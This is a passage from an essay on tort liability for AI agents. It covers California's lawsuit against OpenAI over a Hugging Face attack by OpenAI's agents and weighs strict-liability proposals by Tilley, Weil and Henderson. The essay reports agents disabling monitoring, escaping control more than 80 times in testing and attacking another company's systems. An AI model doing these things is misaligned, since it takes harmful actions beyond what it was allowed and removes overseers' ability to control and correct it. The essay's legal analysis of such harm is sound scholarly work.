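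The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI and others identified some of these incidents only after the attack, so the number is weaker evidence of what the company knew in July than it may appear. It is much stronger evidence that OpenAI has been on notice since then.

The state's case relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cites the company's October announcement that agents had been able to disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is risky, but saying nothing might be no safer, because the state also objects to what OpenAI withheld. According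 to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, the company answered a September subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

Without relying on a special rule for AI, California argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. The state wants a court to order changes, make the company give up profits from the practices and impose fines of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the fines would total only $200,000, so the other orders probably matter more. None of this would compensate Hugging Face for its losses.

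OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. His reply is a reasonable complaint about unequal treatment but an awkward defence, because if every major lab had recognised the problem before July, the attack was easier to foresee. As of early December 2026, no ruling had been reported, and the state's allegations remain unproven.

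### Strict liability for agents that replace people

The database company would not need to prove foresight or carelessness under strict liability. Tilley defends such a rule as a matter of justice, arguing that people owe one another human attention and that a person who hands a task over completely to a machine gives up the chance to provide it. That wrongs whoever gets hurt, even if the machine is efficient and usually safe. If the machine only assists a person who stays in control, the ordinary negligence rule applies.

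Tilley illustrates the distinction with journalism. The Associated Press used a program that wrote and published financial stories without an editor. The program misread a Netflix stock split as a fall in the share price and published a false story. Tilley would hold the Associated Press strictly liable for any resulting injury. A reporter who used a program to analyse court records, then did the interviews and writing herself, would be liable only if she was careless.

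Under this approach, the firm would be strictly liable for its purchasing agent because it let the agent act without approval. This avoids the problem Kolt identified in agency law, where an operator might reduce its liability by giving up control. But a firm could have an employee click "approve" 500 times a day and claim that a human was in charge. Courts would have to decide whether the employee had enough time and information to stop a bad order.

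The theory also depends on machines being unable to understand the people they affect. One agent's refusal to join the Hugging Face attack suggests that this is harder to assume now than it was in 2022. Tilley could reply that, whatever the agent does, the firm has still given up its own chance to take care.

American law generally reserves this kind of strict liability for uncommon activities. In practice, strict liability for AI agents might then disappear just as they became common enough to injure many people. Tilley accepts the restriction, reasoning that a community that embraces a technology has accepted its risks. But Tilley warns judges not to assume consent when powerful companies introduce a technology that others cannot avoid. The database company, for instance, never chose to have other firms' agents on the internet. Tilley also notes that Shavell has questioned the restriction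 altogether, since common activities such as driving can cause many injuries.

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) focuses more on disasters too large for any company to pay for. It proposes making developers of advanced AI strictly liable. It would also let courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that a developer pays for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

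The agent with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage has an expected damage of $100,000 a year. Suppose the same fault also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $1 million accident. If a court added $10 million to the damages for each small accident, the developer would expect to pay an extra $100,000 a year, which equals the expected damage from the disaster.

A $20,000 safeguard that halved both chances would then be worth buying for any company with more than about $4 million, rather than only those with more than $4 billion. But the method works only if small accidents and disasters have the same causes. It also requires a court to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

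Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, argues against applying strict liability to all AI harms. An AI-enabled treadmill is less risky than an AI demolition robot, so one rule for both makes little sense. Henderson thinks negligence and product liability are flexible enough for most cases, as they have been for earlier technologies. Legislatures could write specific rules for activities that might cause a catastrophe, and insurance could cover most harm for which nobody is legally at fault.

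The treadmill is a good argument against a single rule for everything called AI, but not against strict liability for agents with broad access to other people's systems. The reliance on insurance is less convincing now that insurers can exclude AI harm from ordinary business policies.

Henderson also objects that no current theory of tort law could justify one system for harm by AI and another for everything else. But the law already treats the two differently, in a way that favours firms using AI. Even a careful employer must pay if a buyer it employs carelessly corrupts another company's database at work, but it probably owes nothing if an AI agent does the same. Firms would lose that advantage if they were strictly liable whenever an AI agent did something that would be a wrong if done by an employee.
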